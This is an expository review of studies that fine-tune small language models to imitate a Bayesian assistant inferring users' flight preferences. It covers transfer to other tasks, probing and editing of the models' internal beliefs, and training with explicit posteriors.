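Over the five rounds of a training conversation, the Bayesian Assistant was wrong about 40 percent of the time. Qiu and colleagues had hypothesized that these mistakes would be useful, because copying its best guesses might teach a model to stay uncertain and keep revising its beliefs.

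The worked example suggests a more specific reason. After the user has chosen flight A, a model cannot determine from the conversation whether the user will choose D or E next. Oracle teaching gives D as the target in two thirds of such conversations and E in the other third, so the model is trained on different targets for identical evidence. Bayesian teaching always gives D, because the Assistant averages over the possible users and bases its recommendation only on information the model can also see.

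In principle, oracle teaching should lead to the same result. A model that fitted the oracle's answers perfectly would give D a probability of two thirds and E one third, as Bayes' rule implies. If it then chose the more likely flight, it would match the user at least as often as the Assistant does. Since the correct answers contain all the necessary information, the advantage of Bayesian teaching must lie in how easily a model can extract that information from limited training. But a shortage of data may not fully explain the advantage, because Qiu and colleagues trained on more conversations and saw no significant improvement.

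Being easy to copy is not enough to make a good teacher, either. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a later study that also used Bayesian teachers, students trained on an ordinary language model predicted their teacher's moves more accurately than the other students did, but that model was not the best teacher.

Qiu and colleagues tested two alternative explanations, using Gemma. The first was that wrong answers of any kind might help by stopping the model from memorising its training data. They replaced 40 percent of the oracle's recommendations with randomly chosen wrong flights, and final accuracy fell to 45 percent, from 61 percent with ordinary oracle teaching. Random errors therefore reduce accuracy, so the Assistant's errors must help because of how they relate to the evidence.

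The second explanation was that the Assistant had an unfairly good prior, because it assumed that all 624 users were equally common, which was true in the simulation. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained Gemma on two more versions of the Assistant, both with wrong priors. One used the preferences that untrained Gemma expected users to have, and the other used the reverse. Final accuracy was 76 percent with the correct prior, 71 percent with Gemma's own and 66 percent with the reversed one. Training on the version with the reversed prior still gave higher accuracy than training on a teacher who knew every answer.

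This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build such a teacher for a real task, where the correct prior is rarely known. However, it only shows what happens when the prior is wrong. The Assistant's likelihood was still exactly right for the simulated users, so each choice moved its beliefs towards the truth, even when it started from the reversed prior. A teacher with a wrong likelihood would update incorrectly on the choices themselves, and Qiu and colleagues did not train a model on one.

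The two sets of conversations also differ in how often users correct the assistant, which neither experiment isolates. The oracle never makes a mistake, so a model trained on its conversations never sees a correction. During the test, the model does make mistakes and has to learn from corrections. The Bayesian Assistant's conversations are full of them. The version of the oracle with random errors has them too, but it also trains the model to repeat the errors, so its poor score doesn't show whether seeing corrections helps. A cleaner test would keep the wrong recommendations in the conversation and train the model only on the right ones. Some of the 15-point gap between oracle and Bayesian teaching in Gemma could come from the missing corrections rather than from anything to do with uncertainty.

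### Choices and stated preferences

A model can recommend the right flights without being able to report what the user wants. To compare these abilities, Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preference for each feature on a scale from 1 to 5 and read the probabilities of the five number tokens. They fed these probabilities into the Assistant's decision rule and checked how often the resulting recommendation was correct. The method treats the four features as independent, so it may miss some of what a model has inferred, such as that the user cares about either price or duration but not both.

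| Model | | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | its own recommendations | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| | recommendations from its ratings | 48 | 64 | 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | its own recommendations | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| | recommendations from its ratings | 47 | 66 | 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | its own recommendations | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| | recommendations from its ratings | 34 | 36 | 36 |

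Training on recommendations also improved Gemma's and Llama's ratings, although no training example contained a rating. Before training, these two models' ratings were a better guide to the user's preferences than their recommendations were. But Qwen's ratings stayed close to chance while its recommendations improved by 31 points, and the two led to the same flight only 35 percent of the time. A developer who asked the trained Qwen what a customer wanted would have learned almost nothing about why it recommended what it did. Sun and colleagues found the same split when they rewarded models only for good decisions. Neither ratings nor recommendations can show whether the trained models hold Bayesian beliefs internally.

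Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma directly on beliefs, using the Assistant's estimates of the user's preferences after each round. These estimates were not strictly posteriors, since they used only the single most probable set of weights. After this training, Gemma's ratings of the user's preferences led to the right flight 79 percent of the time, but its own recommendations were right only 55 percent of the time. Training on estimates and recommendations together gave 79 and 78 percent, the best results in the study and close to the Assistant's 81 percent. Estimating the user's preferences and acting on them appear to be partly separate skills for a model of this size, and each improves most when the training data include it.

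### Transfer to other tasks

Bayesian teaching is useful mainly if training a model on an artificial problem makes it better at real problems for which nobody can write a program to compute the exact posterior. A company that had such a program could run it instead of training a model. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the training transfers, using tasks progressively less like the training data.

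The test closest to the training task was the flight task itself with between two and eight features, including new ones such as layover time and the number of checked bags. With eight features there are 390,624 possible users, so a model could not succeed just by recognising users from its training. Both kinds of training still improved greatly on the untrained models, and Bayesian teaching remained clearly better than oracle teaching. The trained models became less accurate as features were added, but so did the Assistant, and the gap between the models and the Assistant grew only moderately.

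The next task used hotels, described by distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities, and had the same structure as the flight task. The task least like the flight task was online shopping with real product listings. Each simulated shopper has a few goals, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL, and the model has to infer them from the shopper's choices among products with long, messy descriptions. There is no exact Bayesian program for this task, so the researchers used models fine-tuned directly on shopping conversations as the reference. The figures are again final-round accuracy in percent.

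| Task | Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

Gemma did well on hotels, but not as well as on flights. It was 15 points behind the Assistant on hotels and five points behind on flights, even though the underlying mathematics is the same and both tasks include price. It also learned less from each conversation, gaining 13 points between the first and last rounds compared with 19 on flights. A general procedure for updating should have carried over with little or no drop, so the model seems to have learned something that works best on flights and only partly transfers to hotels.

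The shopping results are more impressive than the flight results, because the training data contained nothing like a product listing. Bayesian teaching raised Gemma's score by 19 points and Qwen's by 26. These gains are harder to interpret, because Gemma and Llama already improved during a shopping conversation without training, by eight and nine points. After Bayesian teaching, they improved by 14 and 13. Most of Gemma's advantage over its untrained version appeared after the first round, when it scored 59 percent compared with 46. Gemma could have learned more from the first choice, or training on any conversation in this format could help a small model pick products that fit what it has seen, regardless of how it handles uncertainty.

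The comparison with oracle teaching helps separate these possibilities, since both kinds of training use the same format. On hotels, Bayesian teaching was significantly better for all three models. On shopping, it was significantly better for Gemma and Llama, but Qwen's three-point advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Oracle teaching alone accounts for 23 points of Qwen's 26-point gain. So the extra benefit of a Bayesian teacher transfers to the shopping task, but not reliably in every model.

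Gemma did better still when trained directly on shopping. It scored 76 percent after one round, more than the flight-trained version scored after five. A developer who can collect conversations from the real task should probably use them. Qiu and colleagues recommend Bayesian teaching when such data would be hard or expensive to get.

### Real people as users

For the last test, Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 people recruited online. Each person rated their preferences for the four flight features and then chose a flight from each of five sets of three. The models had to predict these choices.

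Untrained models did surprisingly well with real people at the start, then failed to improve. Most of the participants wanted cheap flights, so a model could guess many of their choices without learning anything about the individual. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a Google Research article about the project, describes the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option as a typical shortcut of untrained models. This shortcut doesn't help in the simulation, where as many users prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those that real participants had reported, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to about 60 percent.

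The 37 percent isolates the model's failure to learn, but it is not a fair estimate of how badly the model would serve real customers, because the simulated population makes its prior useless. Bayesian teaching with a uniform prior may also weaken a prior that is useful with real customers. In one version of the test, Qiu and colleagues replaced the participants' actual choices with the ones that their stated preferences implied. Untrained Gemma was the most accurate model before it had seen any choices, but it got worse as the conversation continued. Gemma with Bayesian teaching started lower and finished highest. An airline with mostly one-off customers might therefore prefer the untrained model, while one that sees the same customers repeatedly would prefer the trained one.

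This explanation has a gap. When asked what it expected of users before seeing any of their choices, untrained Gemma gave a high probability to "no preference" on every feature except the number of stops, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro reported the expected preference for cheap, short and early flights. Gemma may have relied on a sensible prior that its ratings didn't reflect, but the ratings don't support this.

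In the real conversations, the models with Bayesian teaching improved from round to round and always beat those with oracle teaching, but they beat the untrained models only in some model families. All the scores were much lower than the 70 to 80 percent that trained models reached with simulated users, mainly because people often chose flights that contradicted their stated preferences. Participants chose the flight that scored best on their own ratings only 60 percent of the time. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the participants' inconsistency. Some of the mismatch could also come from the scoring formula, which assumes that each feature contributes separately and in proportion. For example, someone who refuses to fly for more than ten hours at any price has consistent preferences that don't fit the formula.

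In this setting the fine-tuned models did better than the Bayesian Assistant they had learned from. The Assistant's calculations are exact only if users never deviate from their weights, so an approximate copy can do better when users make mistakes. If the user in the worked example, who wants a cheap flight, picks the expensive flight C by mistake in the first round, the Assistant gives all three cheap-flight candidates a likelihood of 0. It then assigns probability 1 to the user caring only about duration, and the user's later choices cannot change this.

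A program that allowed for mistakes could recover from the same slip. If it gave a likelihood of 0.9 to the choice that fits a candidate's weights and 0.05 to each of the other two, the three cheap-flight candidates would each keep a probability of about 0.05, and a few more choices could raise the probability of the right one again. The trained models behave a little more like this program. In a simulation where users sometimes chose a flight other than their favourite, Gemma with Bayesian teaching was more accurate than the Assistant when such choices made up between 10 and 60 percent of the total.

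This result shows that a fine-tuned model was more robust to noise than one particular symbolic program, whose likelihood was wrong for these users. Qiu and colleagues take it as a sign that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic programs in general. Testing that claim would require a comparison with a Bayesian program that expects users to make mistakes, which would need only a small change to the existing one. The result still has some practical value, since the students did not learn their teacher's worst flaw, perhaps because nothing in their training showed how the Assistant behaves when a user contradicts themselves.

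### How far the evidence reaches

In all of these tasks, the model infers someone's preferences from their choices, and every conversation has three options per round and feedback after each recommendation. The experiments don't show that a model trained on flight choices would respond any better to a tester's bug report, a medical test result or a witness whose reliability is in doubt. In those cases the model has to judge how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, whereas in the flight task it can succeed by working out which customers would have made a given choice. Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that the results suggest models can absorb the core principles of Bayesian inference and become capable of reasoning across domains, which is a broader claim than the experiments support.

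In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) describe the transfer more cautiously, calling the new tasks structurally similar to the flight task. They train on a wider range of evidence, with full posteriors as targets.

There also seems to be no independent replication so far. The closest is a study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, but they tested the existing trained models on the same task, and two of the co-authors, Linlu Qiu and Tal Linzen, also co-wrote the original paper. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest trying other tasks with a known Bayesian solution next.

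Another limit is that Qiu and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, because larger ones were beyond their computing budget. They leave open whether the method would help larger models or those trained to reason at length. Bigger models had less to gain even in 2025, since Llama 3 70B was already at 58 percent without this training. A current reasoning model might be able to list the candidate preferences and eliminate them one by one, so training it to copy the Assistant would mostly save time.

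Finally, the training gives the model practice in responding to what the user reveals, but not in ignoring remarks that carry no information. In the flight conversations, the instructions always have the same wording, and everything that changes from round to round is either an option to choose from or genuine evidence about the user. A real customer might add that a colleague recommends the second flight, and these experiments don't show whether Bayesian teaching would make a model more or less likely to be swayed by that remark.

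## Whether the trained model holds Bayesian beliefs or only imitates choices

Gemma 2 9B's choices match the Bayesian Assistant's much more often after Bayesian teaching than after oracle teaching. The model might be tracking what each user probably wants, or it might have learned shortcuts that usually lead to the same flight. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to find out which by examining the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained.

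### Different beliefs, same recommendations

The Assistant scores flights using the average of the weights it considers possible, so two beliefs with the same averages always lead to the same recommendation. Suppose one assistant is sure that a user's weights on price and duration are both −0.5. Another agrees about duration but thinks the price weight is equally likely to be −1 or 0. Both have an average price weight of −0.5, so they recommend the same flight from any list.

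The two assistants will sometimes recommend different flights, but only after they see more evidence. Suppose the user prefers a flight with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.8 to one with a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.4. A user with a price weight of −1 would score these flights at −0.6 and −1.0, and a user with a price weight of 0 would score them at −0.4 and −0.2. The undecided assistant therefore concludes that the weight is −1. The confident assistant had predicted the same choice, with scores of −0.5 and −0.6, so it keeps its estimate of −0.5.

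Agreement over many rounds rules out more of the alternatives, but tests of a model's outputs alone can't rule out all of them. Yamin and colleagues proved this for their two conditions on stated beliefs. A model that meets both conditions is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief, but a model that misreports its beliefs skilfully enough could also meet them.

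Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore set four requirements for a Bayesian model. It should act like the Assistant, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs when it recommends a flight, and turn them into a recommendation as the Assistant does. They compared untrained Gemma with versions trained with oracle teaching and Bayesian teaching.

### Acting like the Assistant

Replacing one of the user's earlier choices with a random one didn't significantly reduce either trained model's agreement with the Assistant, but replacing three did. High agreement on noisy conversations isn't necessarily good, because the noise also made the Assistant less accurate. Its recommendations matched the user's true preference 81 percent of the time on the original conversations, 68 percent with one random choice and 42 percent with three.

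A better comparison uses the probabilities that a model gives to all three flights, read from the tokens "1", "2" and "3". The Assistant needs probabilities too, so Tsvilodub and colleagues gave it a softmax rule,

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathrm{EU}(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta\,\mathrm{EU}(o')}}$$

where EU(*o*) is the score of flight *o* averaged over the Assistant's belief. With β = 0 every flight is equally likely, and a very large β puts nearly all the probability on the best one. At β = 1 the Assistant gave its favourite flight an average probability of only 0.46, while both trained models gave theirs more than 0.7. The researchers chose β = 4, which fitted both models best. When a model and the Assistant agreed on the best flight, the KL divergence between their probabilities was 0.10 for Bayesian teaching and 0.26 for oracle teaching. When they disagreed, it was 0.38 and 0.90.

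The model's mistakes were also fairly sensible after Bayesian teaching. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second and last choices average probabilities of 52 and 17 percent, compared with 48 and 26 percent after oracle teaching. It also tended to be less decisive when the Assistant was, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 after oracle teaching.

A slightly noisy Bayesian would behave this way, but so would a good imitator, because a small error in any approximation can reverse the order of two flights with almost the same expected score. The training data also contained only the Assistant's single recommendation in each round, so a probability of 0.74 may express the model's uncertainty about what the Assistant would say rather than about what the user wants.

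### Finding the beliefs in the activations

Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, each of which produces a new set of activations for every token. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted linear probes to these activations to predict the Assistant's beliefs. For each of the four flight features, a probe predicted the probability the Assistant gave to each of the five possible weights. The belief after round four is the prior for round five, and the belief after round five is the posterior. Other probes predicted the change in belief from round three to round four, or the Assistant's probabilities for the three flights.

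| Quantity read from the activations | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: KL divergence from the Assistant's | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Posterior: KL divergence from the Assistant's | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Update: correlation with the Assistant's | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Best flight: agreement with the Assistant | 0.71 | 0.87 |

These are the results at the best layers. For the prior, a uniform guess would have a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25 in both trained models, and the choice of flight emerged in the same part of the network. Tsvilodub and colleagues treat the update as a stand-in for the likelihood. The match is loose because the size of an update under Bayes' rule also depends on the prior.

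The user's choices are all in the prompt, so the probe might be doing the inference itself. Gemma before fine-tuning is a good control because it gets the same prompts. Its probes for the prior did about as well as a uniform guess, so fine-tuning must have put the information into a form that a linear probe can extract.

The probes could also miss part of what the model believes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined models inferring the mean and spread of a set of numbers, and found that their posteriors lay along curved surfaces in the activations, which took several linear probes to read. If flight preferences are represented on a similarly curved surface, part of the 0.25 is the probe's error and not the model's.

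In the noisy conversations, the decoded beliefs were much too confident, with a divergence of 0.52 to 0.58 after Bayesian teaching. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that the probes learned a bias towards confident beliefs because they had been fitted to noise-free data. Raising the decoded probabilities to the power of about 0.2 and rescaling them cut the divergence to below 0.1. But that operation flattens any belief, right or wrong; for example, it turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.61 and 0.39. Because the Assistant's beliefs are also fairly flat on this data, the improved match is weak evidence that the model handles noise properly.

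A more serious problem is that these beliefs may not guide the recommendations. If they did, the model should give the three flights probabilities closer to the Assistant's when its decoded belief is closer to the Assistant's, but a regression across conversations found no such relationship. The decoded flight probabilities did predict the model's actual ones, but this is hardly surprising because the researchers decoded them at the position where the model produces its answer.

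Tsvilodub and colleagues reply that the model's probabilities could be wrong for reasons unrelated to its belief, especially when the flights are nearly tied. The measure may also be at fault, because the KL divergence between the confident and undecided assistants' beliefs is infinite even though they recommend exactly the same flights. A regression on the average weights would have been a fairer test, since the Assistant's rule uses only those. Either way, a probe can't show that a model uses what it encodes, so the researchers changed the beliefs and looked at what happened to the recommendations.

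### Changing a belief

To make the model "believe" that a user strongly prefers, say, short flights, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the 500 training conversations in which the Assistant held that belief most strongly. They averaged the model's activations over these conversations to get a prototype *v*, then mixed it into the activations *h* in a new conversation,

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,v$$

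with α = 0.5. They made this edit just after the user's fourth choice, at that token and the next 32, in eight consecutive layers. They also set the Assistant's belief about the same feature to its extreme value and recorded whether its recommendation changed.

The model should switch to the Assistant's new flight when the Assistant switches, and keep its recommendation when the Assistant keeps its own. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success rates in these two situations, so a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5. Gemma scored 0.77 after Bayesian teaching and 0.52 after oracle teaching. A random vector of the same size barely changed the recommendations.

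The random vector shows only that an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough. The results from eight prototypes, one for each direction of each feature, are more convincing because all of them scored between 0.75 and 0.81 after Bayesian teaching. When an edit changed the recommendation, the model chose the right new flight about 84 percent of the time. In most failures, the recommendation stayed the same, which happened more often when the edit called for only a small change in belief.

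In the trials used to choose the settings, reducing the edit from 32 tokens to four cut the share of successful switches from 82 to 24 percent, so the information seems to be spread over many positions. Edits in the upper layers had no effect, even though probes could still decode the belief there.

Other networks show the same mismatch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that their final layers contained information about the count that did not affect the answer. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read three properties of a sequence of brackets, but the network used only one. A simple possible explanation for Gemma is that by the upper layers, the model has already copied the information it needs to the position where it writes the answer, so changing the original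 would no longer affect the answer.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the oracle-taught model doesn't seem to use its encoded beliefs. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayesian-taught model. The oracle-taught model improves from round to round, so it must be using some information about the user, and a different edit might have found that information.

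The test does not show whether the model uses its uncertainty. Each edit pushes the model towards an extreme preference on one feature, so a model that stored only four average weights, with no probabilities attached, could pass. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a finer test for networks that track the beliefs of interacting agents. It mixes in varying amounts of an alternative belief and compares the network's predictions with those that Bayes' rule would give. Another option would be to edit the belief earlier and let the user make more choices afterwards. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models edits to activations as shifts in a model's belief that combine with the evidence in the prompt. If that is right, contrary choices should gradually overcome an injected preference, and do so faster when the model is less certain.

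*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that language models can hold and use something like a posterior without special training. The researchers gave six open models long strings of letters produced by a process with hidden states. Linear probes recovered the correct posterior over those states, explaining 83 to 99 percent of its variation at the best layers. When the researchers replaced this posterior with a different one, the models' predictions shifted to match, but injecting a random belief did not move them towards that target. The researchers caution that next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the posterior, so an edit might work through those probabilities alone. The task is also ordinary next-token prediction over thousands of tokens, which is much closer to what language models normally do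 than inferring a customer's preferences from five choices.

### As Bayesian as its beliefs allow

A model with an accurate belief can still recommend the wrong flight if it combines the belief with the options badly. To test the beliefs separately from how the model uses them, Tsvilodub and colleagues injected each model's prototypes into the other. Beliefs from the Bayesian-taught model raised the oracle-taught model's balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.61, while beliefs from the oracle-taught model lowered the Bayesian-taught model's from 0.77 to 0.61. The researchers infer that Bayesian teaching improved both the beliefs and the model's ability to act on them. But the two models were fine-tuned separately, so the same pattern of activations may not have the same effect in both, which could explain some of the drop from 0.77.

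They also bypassed the model's own decision-making. They read its prior with the probes, calculated the average weight for each feature and gave these averages to the Assistant's exact rule, which then chose a flight. If these choices match the Assistant's much more often than the model's own choices do, the model is failing to use information it has.

| Model | Training | Agreement using the exact rule | Gain over the model's own recommendations |
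|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Oracle | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| | Bayesian | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| | Bayesian | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Oracle | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| | Bayesian | 0.80 | 0.07 |

With Bayesian teaching, Gemma's own recommendations are almost as good as those calculated exactly from the same beliefs. This result is the basis for the claim in the paper's title that the trained model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. On this account, its remaining disagreements with the Assistant come mainly from inaccurate beliefs. The oracle-taught version has worse beliefs and also fails to use some of the information in them.

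The claim depends heavily on the probes. The 0.86 measures how well an exact rule does with only the part of the belief that a linear probe recovers. If the probe misses something, the full beliefs would allow better recommendations than the model makes. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that noisy decoding may explain some of the remaining gap. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean similar decisions. After Bayesian teaching, the KL divergence between the exact rule's probabilities and Gemma's own was 0.106, more than ten times the divergence between the exact rule's probabilities and the Assistant's. The claim therefore fits the model's top choices better than its probabilities.

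Untrained models can also fail to act on what they know. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid towards a goal. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. Reasoning before each move made its actions more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise.

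### Using evidence one piece at a time or all at once

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether a reasoner updates after every choice or combines all the choices at the end. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to find out which method Gemma uses after Bayesian teaching by restricting its attention, the mechanism that lets a network use information from earlier tokens when processing a later one.

One restriction let each recommendation draw only on the latest feedback, so the model would have to carry a running belief forward from earlier rounds. Agreement with the Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56. The other restriction let the final recommendation draw on every earlier round but stopped the rounds in between from building on one another, and agreement fell only to 0.68. Blocking the same number of tokens at random reduced agreement to between 0.28 and 0.38. The model thus appears to rely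 more on combining the earlier rounds at the end than on updating a running belief, though it had never encountered such restrictions in training and both disrupted it.

This fits what Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) found in *Counting on Thinking* when they tested seven models without special training. They showed each model one letter per turn and then asked which of two letters had appeared more often. A running tally would solve the problem, but without reasoning the models did about as well as guessing and relied too much on the last few letters. With reasoning, they went back over the letters and counted them again. Bayesian teaching seems to have avoided that bias towards recent evidence, since changing the order of the choices made no difference, but the model apparently did not learn to keep a running tally. Combining all the evidence at the end is manageable for five rounds of flights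 but may be much harder over a long conversation.

### Other models and other tasks

Tsvilodub and colleagues overstate how far their pattern holds across model families. Llama's results resemble Gemma's, though editing its beliefs had a weaker effect. Qwen also agreed with the Assistant more often after Bayesian teaching than after oracle teaching, and probes could read its prior. However, changing that prior had almost no effect on its recommendations, and the exact rule scored seven points higher than those recommendations, a slightly larger gap than after oracle teaching. Qwen is also the model whose stated ratings of user preferences stayed near chance. It may well have learned to recommend flights without using the beliefs that the probes find.

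Probing may be less necessary for stronger models. Smolin and Wilder inferred each model's belief jointly from many different outputs, then tested whether a single stated probability could replace it. For the best models, the stated probability retained over 90 percent of the inferred belief's power to predict the model's other responses. It was a much poorer substitute in weak models, so probing may still be needed for the models trained on flights, which are small.

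All the internal tests use the flight task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a philosophical paper, proposes that a belief representation should be accurate, coherent, used by the model and uniform, meaning that the model represents beliefs the same way across subjects. These experiments don't test for uniformity. Applying the probes and prototypes from the flight task to the hotel task, which also includes price, would test it directly. If they still worked, the partial transfer to hotels would seem to reflect a general way of tracking preferences that the model applies less well to unfamiliar features. If they failed, the model would probably have learned something specific to flights.

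## Training with explicit posteriors as targets or rewards

Bayesian teaching trains a model on the flights the Bayesian Assistant recommends, but not on the probabilities behind those recommendations. A program that computes a posterior can supply much more training material. Researchers have used such programs to train how models ask questions, state probabilities, and choose actions after stating those probabilities. In some of this work, the model learns to copy the program's output. In the rest, the posterior determines a reward for the model's own attempts.

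### Learning what to ask

In the flight task, the user makes a choice in every round, whatever the assistant does. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia trained a model on tasks where it has to decide what to find out. In the film task, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight film attributes. The model asks ten questions about which of two films the user prefers, then recommends one of 40 films the user hasn't seen. In the circuit task, three hidden circuits each turn three binary inputs into one output. The model can test 18 of the 24 combinations of circuit and input, then must state all 24 outputs. Another task is a word game, much like Wordle, with 40 possible words.

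The teacher is a program that keeps an explicit probability distribution over the hidden state. For the circuits, it lists every arrangement the available gates could produce (between 252 and 3,924) and gives each a probability. The film weights have too many combinations to list, so the teacher uses variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. Here, that family describes each weight with a separate bell curve.

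The teacher then asks the question *a* with the highest expected information gain,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H[p(y \mid a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y \mid \theta, a)]$$

where *y* is the answer, θ is the hidden state and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. When the hidden state fully determines the answer, the second term is zero, and the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. Suppose four arrangements of the circuits are equally likely. A test on which they split two and two gains 1 bit of information, and a test on which they split three and one gains about 0.81, so the teacher runs the first.

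Li and colleagues ran the teacher on several thousand invented puzzles per task and turned each run into a chat, with the teacher's questions and final answer as the assistant's turns. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these chats and tested it on separate puzzles from a public benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the share of circuit puzzles it solved completely from zero to 92 percent. Much of that gain came from the teacher's choice of questions. When the teacher held the same kind of belief but asked random questions, its student solved only 50 percent.

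They also tried a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the teacher. It solved 0.2 percent of its circuit puzzles, and its student solved none. Yet this student had the lowest validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out training text, at 0.016 compared with 0.061 for the Bayesian teacher's student. Llama was easy to predict because it was repetitive. In the film task, for example, it opened with the same pair of films in 38 percent of conversations. Validation loss is therefore a poor guide for choosing a teacher. The result doesn't rule out other language models as teachers, since Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024 and had to act without writing any reasoning.

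### Writing the belief down

A second version of the chats includes the teacher's belief before each action. For circuits, this is the probability that each of the 24 outputs equals 1. For films, it is an estimate of the eight weights and, at the end, a score for every unseen film. In the word game, the student writes out which words each clue eliminates.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on actions only | Trained on beliefs and actions | Teacher |
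|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: all outputs correct | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Films: best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Word game: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Written beliefs made almost no difference on circuits, where the test results already supply most of the answer. Choosing a film takes more calculation, because the student must infer eight weights from ten answers and then use them to compute 40 scores. To find where the actions-only student went wrong, Li and colleagues gave it the teacher's questions and the user's replies, and it still picked the best film only 8.5 percent of the time. Success rose to 30.5 percent when the recommendation came instead from a near-exact Bayesian calculation using the evidence from the student's own questions, which shows that the student had collected useful evidence but couldn't turn it into a decision.

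Writing a belief down can also make a mistake persist. In 15 test games, a student dropped the secret word from its list of candidates, effectively giving it zero probability, and the word returned to the list in only one of those games. The teacher never makes this error, so the training chats contain no examples of correcting it. The film format has a different gap, because it records the average weights but not their uncertainty.

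### Rewarding the probability or the decision

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to compare rewards for stated probabilities with rewards for decisions. Their diagnosis of recent models, which separates losses due to beliefs from losses due to choices, motivated the comparison. On cases with five features, GPT-5.5 with reasoning lost 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.017 of that came from its probabilities. Without reasoning it lost 0.034, more than half of it from choices that didn't fit its probabilities. Weaker models had trouble choosing consistently. As the penalty for a false alarm rises relative to the penalty for a miss, a coherent decision-maker switches from acting to not acting once, but Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in fewer than half of the five-feature cases.

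For a stated probability p̂ and a correct posterior p\*, the belief reward is 1 − (p̂ − p\*)². In the earlier software release example, the correct probability of a delay after the bug report is 0.46, so an answer of 0.30 earns 1 − 0.16², or 0.974. The decision reward is 1 minus the ratio of the avoidable expected loss to the largest possible loss. Suppose that warning a customer needlessly has a loss of 4 and failing to warn about a real delay has a loss of 6. Warning then has an expected loss of 0.54 × 4 = 2.16, and not warning has an expected loss of 0.46 × 6 = 2.76. The avoidable expected loss from not warning is 0.60, so the decision reward is 1 − 0.60/6 = 0.90.

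A model that warns the customer gets the full decision reward whether it would have stated 0.46 or 0.95. Training covered nine cost ratios, which in principle should determine the probability to within about a tenth, but the decision reward did little to improve stated probabilities. The table shows the change in loss (negative is better) for Qwen3-8B on hail forecasts, where the correct probabilities come from a 56-variable model built by weather experts.

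| What the reward covers | Loss due to stated probability | Total loss, decision in a separate chat | Total loss, decision after stating a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decision only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Probability in half the examples, decision in the other half | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Probability, then a decision that fits it | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

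Rewarding only the probability greatly improved the model's forecasts, but its decisions hardly improved unless the forecast was in its context. Rewarding only the decision improved decisions in a separate chat the most, but most of that gain disappeared when the model had to state a probability first. Mixing the two kinds of example worked well in both formats, so it is the safest choice of the four. Results on clinical notes were broadly similar, with smaller differences between formats.

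The transfer tests changed the decision but not the subject. Models trained on four of the nine cost ratios did about as well on the other five. On clinical notes, decision-only and mixed training still helped when the researchers added a third option, to defer. No model was trained on one subject and tested on another, so these results don't show whether better updating on weather evidence would carry over to medicine.

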